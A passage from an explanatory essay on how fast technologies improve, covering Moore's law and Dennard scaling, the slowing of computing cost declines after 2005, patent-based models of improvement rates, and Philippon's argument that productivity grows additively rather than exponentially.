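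Choosing between them on other grounds is also hard. Nagy and colleagues distrusted the joined exponentials as a forecasting tool, because anyone who allows two trends has no reason to exclude a third. They did not treat the fitted break dates as technological revolutions. Nordhaus has a physical reason for his break, since electronic parts replaced mechanical ones at about that time. But his growth rates by decade match neither curve well. The rate should rise continually under a hyperbola, or stay constant after a single break, but his fell until 1985 and then jumped.

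### Why a fitted singularity means the curve must break

The two curves imply completely different futures. The joined exponentials continue at their second rate for ever. The hyperbola reaches infinity in the year

$$t^* = -\frac{\alpha + 1/\lambda}{\beta}$$

which is when the doubling time reaches zero. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. If $\lambda$ is −0.3 and performance currently doubles in two years, the singularity is less than ten years away. Between one year and one day before it, performance would have to improve about 350 million-fold.

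No hardware can do that, so physical or economic limits would end the growth before $t^*$. The investor Steve Jurvetson, whom Nagy and colleagues cite, noted in 2004 that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. The uncertainties in all six estimates of $t^*$ were also too large for the dates to be meaningful.

Nagy and colleagues also proposed a mechanism that would produce such a curve. In their model, engineers set a new record when they complete the last of many steps. The unit cost at any date depends on how surprising it would be for them to have finished by then. At the singularity, completion is certain and the cost is zero, which again is impossible for a real product. The model could still describe the years before that, but it doesn't help predict when a real technology will leave the curve.

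### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Rapid progress in computing started before the integrated circuit. Nordhaus's figures show that computing power per dollar grew by about 45 percent a year from 1945 to 1980, so the yearly doubling of components that Moore reported in 1965 continued an older trend with new technology. *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (Magee, 2008) records a ten-million-fold improvement in calculation before Moore's forecast.

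Moore's choice of an exponential curve mattered as much as his data. When Magee fitted a logistic curve to the original points, he got a ceiling below 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 the actual figure was about a billion. A forecaster who assumed an S-curve in 1965 would have been right that growth must end someday, but would have set the ceiling too low by a factor of at least 100,000.

Magee also disputed the idea that Moore's law came true because the industry organized itself around the forecast. He counted more than 40 long-term cases of exponential improvement, at rates from about 1 to 45 percent a year, and only Moore's had been predicted. He asked whether a similar forecast for batteries in 1965 would have produced an electric-car battery small enough to hold in one hand. The comparison shows that exponential progress doesn't need a famous forecast, but it doesn't show whether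 shared industry plans helped chipmakers maintain their rate of improvement.

For decades, more transistors also meant faster ones, thanks to Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power that a transistor uses in switching follows

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock speed, or number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of $k$. Capacitance falls by a factor of $k$, they can lower the voltage by the same factor, and the transistor can switch $k$ times as fast. Its power therefore falls by a factor of $k^2$, exactly as its area does. A chip of the same size can then hold $k^2$ times as many transistors and run $k$ times as fast without using more power. Each doubling of the transistor count allowed clock speeds about 41 percent higher.

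*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. Engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. At a fixed voltage, another doubling of density with the usual rise in clock speed would have doubled the heat from each square millimetre. Chipmakers instead held clock speeds roughly steady and put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

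Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide among them. Coyle and Hampton studied scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, whose tests measure both how fast a computer finishes one task and how many tasks it finishes in a given time (throughput). Gains on single tasks slowed around 2005, soon after clock speeds stalled, while throughput kept improving at about its old rate until around 2015. From 1998 onwards, both improved more slowly than a doubling every two years. By contrast, Nordhaus found that computing power grew faster than Moore's law implied from 1982 to 2001.

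### Computing per dollar since 2000

Coyle and Hampton combined these scores with chip prices up to 2022. They report growth rates in base-10 logarithms, so the "25 percent" in their results for early throughput is an 80 percent yearly gain in computing per dollar. The table converts their rates to ordinary yearly growth. CPUs are general-purpose processors, and GPUs are chips first designed for graphics and later used for machine learning because they perform many calculations in parallel.

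| Measure of computing per dollar | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU throughput, whole numbers | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| CPU throughput, decimal numbers | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| CPU single tasks, whole numbers | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| CPU single tasks, decimal numbers | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Average of the four CPU measures | 57% | 23% | 3% |
| GPU | no data | 39% (from 2006) | 20% |

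On the average measure, the doubling time for CPUs lengthened from a year and a half to over 20 years. For GPUs it lengthened from about two years to almost four. This is evidence against extending the hyperbolas that Nagy and colleagues fitted, because doubling times on those curves keep shrinking after 2000.

The CPU average probably exaggerates the technical slowdown. Its last value depends heavily on single tasks with decimal numbers, where the cost of computing rose. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for such processing, partly from AI, may have raised prices, and that the pandemic made chips scarcer after 2020. Their performance scores also come mostly from high-end servers. Throughput growth slowed more steadily and was still 10 to 12 percent a year at the end of the period.

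How fast computing as a whole got cheaper depends on the share done on GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no data on that share, so they assumed it was 1 percent in 2006 and either 5 or 50 percent by 2022. Computing per dollar grew by 4 percent a year after 2015 under the lower assumption and 21 percent under the higher one. Using GPU shares from the Top500 list of supercomputers gives 15 percent. The faster rates are more relevant to AI, which relies on GPUs and similar specialized chips.

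Coyle and Hampton conclude that the decline in computing costs slowed only from the mid-2010s, but their regressions suggest that the slowdown began earlier. In all three versions of the combined index, the logarithmic rate of decline roughly halved after 2005 and fell again after 2015, though the second drop was slight in the version with the most GPUs. The estimates for 2000 to 2005 are imprecise, but the CPU slowdown after 2005 is statistically significant for three of the four measures.

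Huang's law, named after Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, holds that GPU performance doubles about every 1.08 years. The law ignores price, so a more powerful chip counts fully towards it even if it costs more. After 2015, GPU performance per dollar took more than three times as long to double.

### Digital records that slowed

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, which Rieber and a co-author wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI, collects records of growth that did not stay exponential. The clearest case is clock speed, which stopped growing in 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book had used a 2002 industry plan to extend the trend to 2016, but actual speeds fell far short.

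Growth in computer memory capacity slowed in stages. For 20 years, the capacity of new DRAM chips, the standard type of main memory, quadrupled every three years, a growth rate of 59 percent a year. From 1998 it doubled every two years, or 41 percent a year. It doubled only once between 2006 and 2010, or 19 percent a year. The cost of SRAM, a faster type of memory, fell steeply from 1980 to 1990 and more slowly afterwards.

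A trend can also end for reasons unrelated to physics, as it did with hard drives. The cost of a gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat until the time of the review. Companies that had priced their services expecting storage to keep getting cheaper had trouble meeting their commitments.

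Rieber found that computations per dollar, an important metric, was still growing exponentially. Coyle and Hampton's later figures show growth in CPU computing per dollar slowing as early as 2005. These results conflict less than they seem to, because on a chart that covers a century and many factors of ten, a drop in growth from 80 percent to 29 percent is easy to miss in its first few years, especially while performance is still rising.

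### Tuomi and Kurzweil on what is doubling

In 2002 and 2003, the researcher Ilkka Tuomi criticized claims of exponential progress in computing. Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two of Kurzweil's computers could never have existed. The first, which he used at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1967, ran 250,000 instructions per second and cost several million dollars. The second, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran 1 billion instructions per second. Kurzweil accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear.

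Tuomi had not said that. In Rieber's reading, Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth with a constant doubling time, while Kurzweil used it loosely, to mean very rapid growth. Kurzweil's two machines do show that computing per dollar improved several million-fold, which rules out slow progress. But two end points give only an average rate. Both men could be right, because growth can vary widely and still produce an enormous total, as it does in Nordhaus's data, where the rates for individual decades of the same era range from 24 to 110 percent a year.

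Sources differ on which quantity Moore's law describes. Moore's 1965 paper concerned the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component. Nordhaus describes it as transistors per square inch and says that in 1975 Moore expected a doubling every 18 months, but Moore's 1975 paper gives two years. Coyle and Hampton use transistors per chip, with a doubling time of 18 to 24 months. Others apply the name to speed or to computing per dollar. These quantities rose together while Dennard scaling lasted but diverged afterwards, so Moore's law can hold for transistors even when it fails for the speed of a single task.

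### Comparing rates across technologies

Koh and Magee's ranges of growth rates for energy and information do not overlap, but the boundary between digital and other technology is less clear in wider comparisons. In Lienhard's data, the energy of particle accelerators grew by 47 percent a year up to 1960, faster than any of Koh and Magee's information series, and no digital component explains that growth.

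Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied measured performance in 28 technological domains, each a set of inventions that perform one function using one body of knowledge. An exponential curve over time fitted performance well in all 28. When the researchers replaced time with the number of patents, as a measure of effort, the fit was as good in fewer than half of the domains. They concluded that the general form of Moore's law, exponential improvement over time, describes long-term change better when the data come from many different designs.

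A good fit is weak evidence for a constant rate, however. One of their criteria was an $r^2$ above 0.7, where $r^2$ is the share of the variation in the logarithm of performance that the fitted line explains. A technology that improved tenfold by the same absolute amount each year would have an $r^2$ of about 0.9, even though its percentage growth rate fell every year. Koh and Magee's series also looked exponential until Nagy and colleagues tested them against a curve whose growth rate could change. The 28 domains therefore provide useful average rates but much weaker evidence about whether each rate was constant.

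Measured records exist for only a small part of technology. Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee tried to cover the rest by sorting 97 percent of US patents into 1,757 domains and predicting how fast each improves. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the predicted rates run from 2 percent a year for skin treatments such as hair removal to 216 percent for a type of system for exchanging information. More than 80 percent of the domains improve by less than 25 percent a year. The article's text gives a rate of 42 percent for integrated chips, which corresponds to doubling about every two years, while its chart caption gives 36.5 percent. At either rate, chips improve far faster than most technologies, and most of the domains ahead of them are software and algorithms.

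The 1,757 rates are predictions from patent citations. Patents cite earlier patents, forming a network in which some are more central than others. Singh, Triulzi and Magee calculated the average centrality of the patents in each domain and used it to predict the domain's rate of improvement. Earlier work at MIT had measured performance in 30 domains, whose patents make up less than 15 percent of the US total. Singh, Triulzi and Magee assumed that the same relationship between citations and performance holds in the other domains.

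That assumption matters most in software, where the predicted rates are highest. Singh told MIT News that long-term measurements of performance have "rarely, if ever" existed there. A predicted rate of 200 percent a year might reflect real improvement, or it might reflect software patents citing one another in a different pattern from patents for engines and chips. Patent data alone cannot distinguish the two, and there are few measured records to confirm the prediction that software improves faster than chips.

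## Theories of why technologies improve at different rates

Patent data can predict how fast a technology improves without explaining why. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee found faster improvement in fields whose patents are recent and attract many citations. They warned against concluding that the citations cause the improvement.

Research spending is an obvious possible cause of the differences. Magee compared three industries that each spent between 125 and 150 million dollars on research in 1965. By 2004, drug companies were spending 51 billion dollars a year, but by Magee's measures drugs had improved by less than 1 percent a year. Chipmakers were spending 28 billion and chips had improved by 35 percent a year, while turbine makers were spending 9 billion and turbines had improved by 4 percent a year. Three cases are too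 few to rule out an effect of spending, but they led Magee to look for causes in the technologies themselves. He suggested that the rate of improvement depends on how easily engineers can change one part without disturbing others, and on whether a device works better when it is larger or smaller.

### Redesign by trial and error

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a mathematical model of how connections between parts slow improvement. A design has $n$ components, each with its own cost, and a change to any one of them also changes the costs of $d-1$ others. Innovation repeats four steps:

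1. An engineer picks a component at random.
2. The engineer finds the $d$ components whose costs depend on it, including the component itself.
3. Each of these components gets a new, random cost.
4. If the group now costs less in total, the engineer keeps the changes. Otherwise the old design stays.

Progress slows because the better a design is, the harder it is to beat by chance. Suppose a new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and every component now costs a tenth of that maximum. If $d=1$, one attempt in 10 succeeds. If $d=3$, the three new costs must add up to less than three tenths of the maximum, which happens about once in 222 attempts. Once costs have halved, an attempt is half as likely to succeed for $d=1$ and one-eighth as likely for $d=3$.

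In the long run, average cost follows a power law:

$$c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

Here $t$ is the number of attempts, and $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. In the example above, $\gamma$ is 1, so cutting the cost to a tenth takes 10 times as many attempts if $d=1$ and 1,000 times as many if $d=3$. Having more components in total delays the start of the decline but does not affect its eventual rate.

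If attempts rise in proportion to cumulative production, the formula becomes Wright's law. Each doubling of production cuts cost by 50 percent when $\gamma d = 1$ and by about 21 percent when $\gamma d = 3$. Researchers often observe cuts of about 20 percent, close to the second figure, but this doesn't test the model because $\gamma$ is hard to measure independently. If attempts instead grow by a constant percentage each year, cost falls exponentially over time. The model can explain why two technologies improve at different rates with the same effort, but it doesn't explain how effort grows.

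Real components differ in how many others they affect. A component can get cheaper when engineers redesign either it or another component that affects it, so its progress depends on whichever redesign is easiest. The component that is hardest to improve, even by its easiest route, eventually dominates the total cost. When McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components, cost fell fairly steadily if four components were equally slow to improve. If one was slower than all the rest, cost stood still for long periods and then dropped suddenly. By this account, a technology whose cost has long stood still is not necessarily complete in Lienhard's sense.

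The model leaves out much of engineering. It assumes that attempts are random, whereas engineers learn from science and earlier designs. It also assumes a fixed pattern of connections, but engineers can redesign a product to have fewer of them, which McNerney and colleagues suggested would permanently speed up improvement.

### Combining ideas

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, added an explanation of where the attempts come from. They describe invention as combining operating ideas, meaning any know-how that improves a device. For example, the reflection of light inside a dense material is a scientific principle, and a fibre that uses it to carry light is an operating idea. Telecommunications, microscopy and fingerprinting all use that idea, so the model puts all operating ideas in one pool shared by every technology.

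In each time step, each idea gets an average of one chance to combine with another, and each attempt succeeds with probability $P$. An attempt uses two ideas, so a pool of $N$ ideas gains $PN/2$ new ones. The pool therefore grows exponentially at a rate of $K = \ln(1 + P/2)$. With $P = 0.25$, it grows by 12.5 percent per step.

No technology can use every new idea. Following the trial-and-error model, Basnet and Magee assume that the number of ideas a technology absorbs grows as the $1/d$ power of the pool, so 1 percent more ideas in the pool means only a third of a percent more usable ones if $d=3$. Each absorbed idea lets engineers improve a design parameter, such as the size of a part. The effect on performance depends on how performance scales with that parameter. Putting the steps together gives the rate for a technology $J$:

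$$K_J = \pm\frac{A_J}{d_J}K$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $K_J$ | Growth rate of the technology's performance, continuously compounded |
| $K$ | Growth rate of the shared pool of ideas |
| $d_J$ | Average number of components that a change in one component affects, including itself |
| $A_J$ | Scaling exponent: performance is proportional to $s^{A_J}$, where $s$ is the design parameter |
| $\pm$ | Plus if a larger $s$ is better, minus if a smaller $s$ is better |

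With $K = 0.118$ a year, a technology with $A = 1$ and $d = 3$ improves by 4 percent a year, and one with $A = -3$ and $d = 1$ improves by 42 percent. Basnet and Magee consider it reasonable for $d$ to range from 1 to about 6, and they put the magnitude of $A$ for chips at three to four times that for typical machines. With these ranges, the fastest technology could improve 18 to 24 times as fast as the slowest. The measured rates differ by a factor of about 22, but this match is weak evidence because Basnet and Magee chose the range of $d$ instead of measuring it.

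Exponential growth also depends on the assumption that inventors' efforts increase. Every idea gets a chance to combine in every step, so the number of attempts grows as fast as the pool of ideas. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that growth would stall without this increase in effort, and they cite growth in patenting, research spending and the number of engineers to support the assumption.

If inventors could instead try every pair of ideas, attempts would grow with the square of the pool, and the pool would grow hyperbolically. According to *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, faster-than-exponential growth is one consequence of the theory that inventions arise by combination. Combination alone therefore doesn't explain exponential progress, because the shape of the curve also depends on how many combinations people can try.

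Since $A$, $d$ and $K$ are constants, the equation also gives each technology a constant growth rate. Computing per dollar did not grow at a constant rate, so the equation is more plausible as a description of long-run average rates.

### Shrinking transistors and enlarging engines

The model's scaling exponent corresponds to an older argument about miniaturisation. Under Dennard scaling, halving a transistor's dimensions and voltage let a chip of the same size perform eight times as many operations per second without giving off more heat, so each operation used an eighth of the energy. Transistors switched faster because signals travelled shorter distances and less charge had to move. Each transistor also cost less, as long as the cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed about the same.

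Basnet and Magee express this by treating computing speed per unit of volume as proportional to $s^{-3}$, where $s$ is the size of a transistor's features. Making the features 10 percent smaller raises that speed by 37 percent.

Many older technologies improve with size instead, and they gain less from it. The capacity of a blast furnace of linear size $s$ depends on its volume, or $s^3$, while its cost depends mainly on its surface area, or $s^2$. Capacity per dollar is therefore proportional to $s$, and a furnace 10 percent larger in each dimension has only 10 percent more capacity per dollar. Real furnaces come close to this rule. Doubling their capacity raises cost by about 60 percent, so capacity per dollar rises by 25 percent.

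Engines gain even less. Heat escapes through the walls of the combustion chamber, and wall area grows more slowly than volume, so power per litre is roughly $a - b/s$. If a small engine loses 20 percent of its potential power this way, doubling its dimensions cuts the loss to 10 percent, and doubling them again to 5 percent. The total gain in power per litre can never exceed 25 percent. The scaling exponent therefore falls toward zero as the engine grows, although it is a constant in the equation.

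As a machine gets larger, its weight also grows faster than its strength. Weight rises with $s^3$ but the cross-section that supports it rises only with $s^2$, so the stress doubles when every dimension doubles. Running an engine faster increases the stress in its spinning parts with the square of their speed, and burning more fuel in the same space leaves more heat to remove. If the engine drives a vehicle, a higher speed also means more drag. Designers can offset each of these effects with better materials, cooling or shapes, but the physics makes improvement harder for them, whereas for decades it made improvement easier for chip designers.

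Magee used the same contrast to explain limits. A technology that improves by growing cannot improve a trillion-fold, because it would need something like a wind turbine many kilometres high. A technology that improves by shrinking may be able to improve much further. However, he cautioned in 2008 that scaling laws explain a technology's limits more readily than its rate of progress.

Basnet and Magee's 2016 model uses scaling to explain rates of improvement, but with very little data. They estimate that the exponent for chips is at least three times that for combustion engines, and chips improve about seven times as fast. They say a proper test would need reliable exponents for at least 10 technologies. Even for chips, the exponent has not stayed constant, since Dennard scaling ended around 2004. For software, they note only that the mathematics behind a program takes the place of physics,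 and they give no exponent. Their equation therefore cannot be used to calculate how fast software should improve.

### Evidence on interactions between parts

The engineer Daniel Whitney argued that physics also determines how far designers can separate the parts of a machine. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, explain his comparison between chips and high-power machines. Chip designers deliberately mismatch the electrical impedance of neighbouring circuits so that one barely affects the next. Little power passes between them, but a chip only needs to transmit information. A machine that transmits power has to match its parts to do so efficiently, and a change in one part can then require changes in others. High power also produces side effects such as waste heat, and limits on weight and space push designers to give one part several jobs.

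Separable parts have another advantage. As Magee points out, engineers can work on them independently and test many changes without rebuilding the whole system.

Engineers record which parts affect which in charts called design structure matrices. McNerney and colleagues had proposed comparing these charts with historical rates of improvement, but Basnet and Magee found such a chart for only one technology with a known rate, so they used patents instead. For each of 27 technologies, they took about 100 highly cited patents and counted words based on six roots, including "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", which often indicate a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect. These words were most common in aircraft patents and least common in CT scanner patents.

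Technologies whose patents used fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56 (p = 0.002), so the word counts account for about 31 percent of the variation in rates. In 20 random selections of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Basnet and Magee expected a moderate result because the test leaves out scaling.

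The words are a crude measure of interactions. When the researchers read 60 patents closely, "prevent" indicated an interaction 83 percent of the time and "failure" 72 percent. They excluded genome sequencing because its patents contain so many chemical formulas that the word count became meaningless. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since inventors in a slow-moving field may have more unsolved problems to write about. The role of interactions still has better support than the rest of the equation, because scaling has been compared for only two technologies and nobody can directly count the ideas in the shared pool.

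Basnet and Magee also predicted that technologies that improve faster would deviate more from their trends. They cite a study by Farmer and Lafond that found this pattern, but other theories could predict it too.

### Chips, computers and users

One explanation of computing's long exponential growth is that it continued at three levels at once: the chip, the whole computer and the community of users. Growth at one level does not guarantee growth at the others, since faster components do not always make a computer faster, and a faster computer may not sell well enough to pay for the next generation of components.

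Chip engineers benefited from a product made of huge numbers of nearly identical parts. They could double the number of parts by shrinking them, and twice as many parts can carry out twice as many operations. A car has no comparable part that engineers could double to double its mileage, let alone to double it six times, from 25 miles per gallon to 1,600.

A whole computer can still be held back by its memory, data links or cooling, or by the work itself. Amdahl's law gives the speedup from $m$ processor cores when a share $p$ of a task must run in sequence:

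$$S = \frac{1}{p + (1-p)/m}$$

If 10 percent of a task is sequential, 100 cores speed it up about ninefold, and no number of cores can speed it up more than tenfold. But users with more cores often process more data instead of finishing the same task sooner. In that case, Gustafson's law says that the work done in a given time grows by a factor of $p + (1-p)m$, where $p$ is the sequential share and $m$ is the number of cores. In this example, the factor is about 90. Web searches, email services and computer graphics divide easily among cores. Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws help explain why single-task speed fell behind throughput after 2005.

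Users matter because chipmakers need ever more sales to recover the cost of new factories. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. Adoption of any one product usually follows an S-curve, speeding up as early users persuade others and slowing as few potential buyers remain. Sales can therefore keep growing exponentially only if companies find new products and new kinds of customer.

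There is less direct evidence for this argument than for its individual parts. Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws are arithmetic, and S-curves describe the adoption of many products well. But the claim that all three levels must grow exponentially rests mainly on one case, the history of computing. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a computer's usefulness cannot keep growing as fast as its chips improve if its memory, software or market grows much more slowly.

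### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

When one technology's improvement levels off, another can take over its function. Suppose each new technology has a performance ceiling $k$ times as high as the last one's and reaches it $T$ years after the last one reached its own. Performance then multiplies by $k^{1/T}$ a year on average. If each ceiling is ten times as high as the last and the gap is 10 years, performance grows by an average of 26 percent a year. If the gap lengthens to 15 years, the rate falls to 17 percent.

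Successive S-curves produce exponential long-run growth only if new technologies arrive at regular intervals and each raises the performance ceiling by the same ratio. If each raises the ceiling by the same amount instead, growth is linear. If the ratio stays the same but the intervals shrink, growth is superexponential. Exponential growth also requires people to develop each replacement while the old technology is still improving, often before the replacement performs better.

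In Basnet and Magee's simulations, invention stagnates when new basic ideas arrive late. In a more realistic version of their model, no invention can use the same basic idea twice. Five basic ideas allow at most 31 inventions, 10 allow 1,023, and 20 allow more than a million. The number of inventions grows exponentially at first and then levels off in an S-curve until scientific progress provides a new basic idea, which doubles the number of possible inventions.

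At 12.5 percent growth per step, the pool doubles about every six steps, so it needs new basic ideas at least that often to keep growing indefinitely. Two simulations that began with five basic ideas and received new ones too slowly stalled repeatedly and averaged only 4 to 6 percent growth per step. Simulations that began with 20 ideas grew smoothly even when new ones came slowly, because they had so many combinations left to try. Smooth exponential growth can therefore depend on a large stock of old ideas, and a forecaster could not tell from the curve alone that the stock was running out.

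The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Tellis found that the performance of actual products improved in irregular steps instead of along single S-curves. It often stood still for years and then improved a great deal at once. For example, gas-discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps back in the lead. A company that mistook the standstill for the top of an S-curve would have given up on gas-discharge lamps too early.

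*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which estimates how large a technology's next improvement will be and how long it will take to arrive. The model uses the technology's own past, the typical behaviour of other technologies, and conditions such as the number of competing technologies. The researchers tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries, by withholding the last five years of each record and trying to predict them.

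The Step And Wait model gave better forecasts than traditional methods, including the S-shaped Bass and Gompertz curves. Neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law, a similar rule for the density of data on hard disks, held for all the technologies in even one market. Newer technologies improved faster, and technologies that faced more competition improved in smaller steps, with longer waits between them.

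These results are a strong reason not to use a smooth curve for short-term forecasts, but they do not rule out exponential growth over several decades. Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year, and such a record always has steps because it stays flat until someone launches a better product. If the steps multiply performance by a stable average factor and the average wait between them is also stable, the record will still follow a straight line on a logarithmic axis in the long run.

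Companies' choices can also create a plateau. The economist Joshua Gans and his co-authors describe the S-curve as a range of possible outcomes rather than a fixed property of the technology. In their account, the outcome depends on how far entrepreneurs explore new designs or exploit existing ones. Choice mattered, for example, when airlines decided to give up supersonic service.

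## Productivity statistics

A better machine can raise living standards only if people use it to produce more, so economists look for the effect of technical progress in total factor productivity (TFP). They usually assume that TFP grows exponentially, but Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that it has grown by a roughly constant amount each year in nearly every country with good records. If he is right, TFP rose linearly while the cost of computing fell exponentially.

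### Two equations and a forecast

Philippon compared two models:

$$\text{exponential: } A_{t+\tau} = A_t e^{g\tau} \qquad\qquad \text{additive: } A_{t+\tau} = A_t + b\tau$$

Here $A_t$ is TFP in year $t$, $\tau$ is the number of years ahead, $g$ is a constant growth rate and $b$ is a constant yearly increment.

Thomas Philippon's "Additive Growth" compares two forecasts of American total factor productivity (TFP) for 1984 to 2019, one exponential and one a straight line, both based only on data from 1947 to 1983. The two curves fit the earlier data about equally well, but the straight line predicts the later data much better. If TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. A straight line with that slope would reach 1.9 in 1983 and 2.8 in 2019. An exponential through the same 1947 and 1983 values would reach 3.6 in 2019, which is 29 percent too high.

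Philippon argues that American total factor productivity (TFP) rises by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls as the total rises. On this account, the slowdown in productivity growth that has long puzzled economists needs no further explanation. Growth that starts at 2.5 percent a year halves after 40 years, when TFP has doubled, and falls to 1 percent after 60.

Because a forecast from a single date could favour one model by luck, Philippon (2023), in a revised version of *Additive Growth*, made forecasts from every year of the post-war record and updated the estimated trend as new data arrived. The typical ten-year error was 4.7 percent of average TFP for the additive model and 6.4 percent for the exponential. At 20 years, the errors were 6.9 and 11.2 percent.

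Philippon then simulated 5,000 economies whose TFP grew exponentially, with random variation like that of the United States. The additive model gave better forecasts in about a quarter of them, but by more than 1.5 percentage points in only 2 percent. He rejected exponential growth on this basis. However, his four ten-year comparisons, which differ in how fast the trend adjusts and how he measures errors, put the additive model ahead by 1.2 to 1.6 points, and three of the four fall short of 1.5. The post-war record alone suggests that growth is additive but doesn't establish it.

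### Starting from a belief in exponential growth

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, used American data from 1890 to 2022 and let the trend drift in both models. In the additive model, the increment $b_t$ changes a little each year:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + b_t + \sigma_a\varepsilon_t, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + \sigma_u u_t$$

The terms $\varepsilon_t$ and $u_t$ are random shocks, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_u$ set their size. In the exponential model, the growth rate drifts in the same way. The comparison has four steps:

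1. The researchers give the exponential model a prior probability of 90 percent.
2. For each year, each model uses the data available by then to produce a probability distribution for TFP ten years later.
3. Each model's score is the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual outcome.
4. The researchers add up the scores and update the weight on the additive model.

The updated weight is

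$$w = \frac{\pi_A e^{\gamma D}}{\pi_A e^{\gamma D} + \pi_G}$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_G$ are the prior probabilities and $D$ is the additive model's lead in total score. In standard Bayesian updating $\gamma$ is 1, so a lead of 3 multiplies the odds by 20. Noisy data can easily produce a lead that large, so Jones and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.25, which multiplies the odds by only about 2.

The weight on the additive model stayed near 10 percent until about the 1970s. It then rose close to 100 percent and remained there, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. Robert Solow, who pioneered these statistics in 1957, could not have distinguished the two models, because his data ran from 1909 to 1949 and growth sped up around 1930.

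The additive model still outperformed the exponential model when Jones and colleagues let the size of the random shocks change three times in both models. This test was needed because the exponential model assumes that shocks stay the same size in percentage terms, but American TFP growth became much steadier after the Second World War. That assumption could make the model perform worse even if it is right about the trend. The additive model also did better when they ignored the shocks and compared only the central forecasts. Its typical error was 0.26, against 0.40 for the exponential model, on a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1.

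Ten-year forecasts made in consecutive years share nine of their ten years, so one surprise, such as the slowdown of the 1970s, affects many scores. The low value of $\gamma$ offsets this only roughly. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a model in which TFP curves upward, but less than an exponential. Their evidence against a steady exponential is therefore stronger than their evidence for an exactly straight line.

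### Other countries and professional forecasters

In 2023 Philippon found that the additive model gave better ten-year forecasts for all 23 countries in his main data set. But many of these countries were catching up with the United States, and growth usually slows as a country closes the gap. A falling percentage rate is therefore weaker evidence for the additive model in those countries than in the United States.

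The increments were not constant everywhere either. The table gives Philippon's average yearly increments as a percentage of American TFP in 1947.

| Economy | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Euro area | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Japan | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Denmark | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Sweden | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Philippon considers the falls in the euro area and Japan genuine slowdowns, larger than the end of catching up would explain. They also show the risk of extending a straight line, since doing so in 1990 would have predicted far too much growth for either economy.

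Taiwan provides a clearer test of whether growth is linear or exponential because its TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017. Halfway through that period, a straight line would be 34 percent above an exponential with the same end points, and Taiwan's record is close to the straight line. China's record is ambiguous. Its TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then grew rapidly, with some acceleration from 2000 to 2010. In the abstract of their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Jones and colleagues claim "strong evidence" only for the United States and describe international data as consistent with additive growth.

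Since 1992, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists how fast output per hour will grow over the next ten years. Jones and colleagues converted the answers into TFP forecasts, which matched the additive model much better than the exponential one. Forecasts by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers also matched the additive model, except for optimistic ones from 2017 to 2021. The additive model predicted actual TFP better than either group did, especially between 2010 and 2020.

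This is weak evidence about the shape of growth. At 1 percent a year, an exponential and a straight line differ by only 0.5 percent after ten years, so a ten-year forecast cannot show which curve the forecaster assumed. The forecasters may simply have expected slow growth, which the additive model also predicts.

### Capital, education and the choice of scale

TFP is a residual, so its size depends on the formula that relates output to capital and labour. Philippon used a standard one:

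$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $\alpha$ is about 0.3. When TFP rises, capital becomes more profitable, so firms invest more. If they invest until the last unit of capital just earns its cost, and that cost is constant, output per hour is proportional to $A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, or about $A^{1.43}$. Raising TFP from 1 to 2 then increases output per hour from 1 to 2.7, a gain of 1.7, while raising it from 2 to 3 increases output per hour to 4.8, a gain of 2.1.

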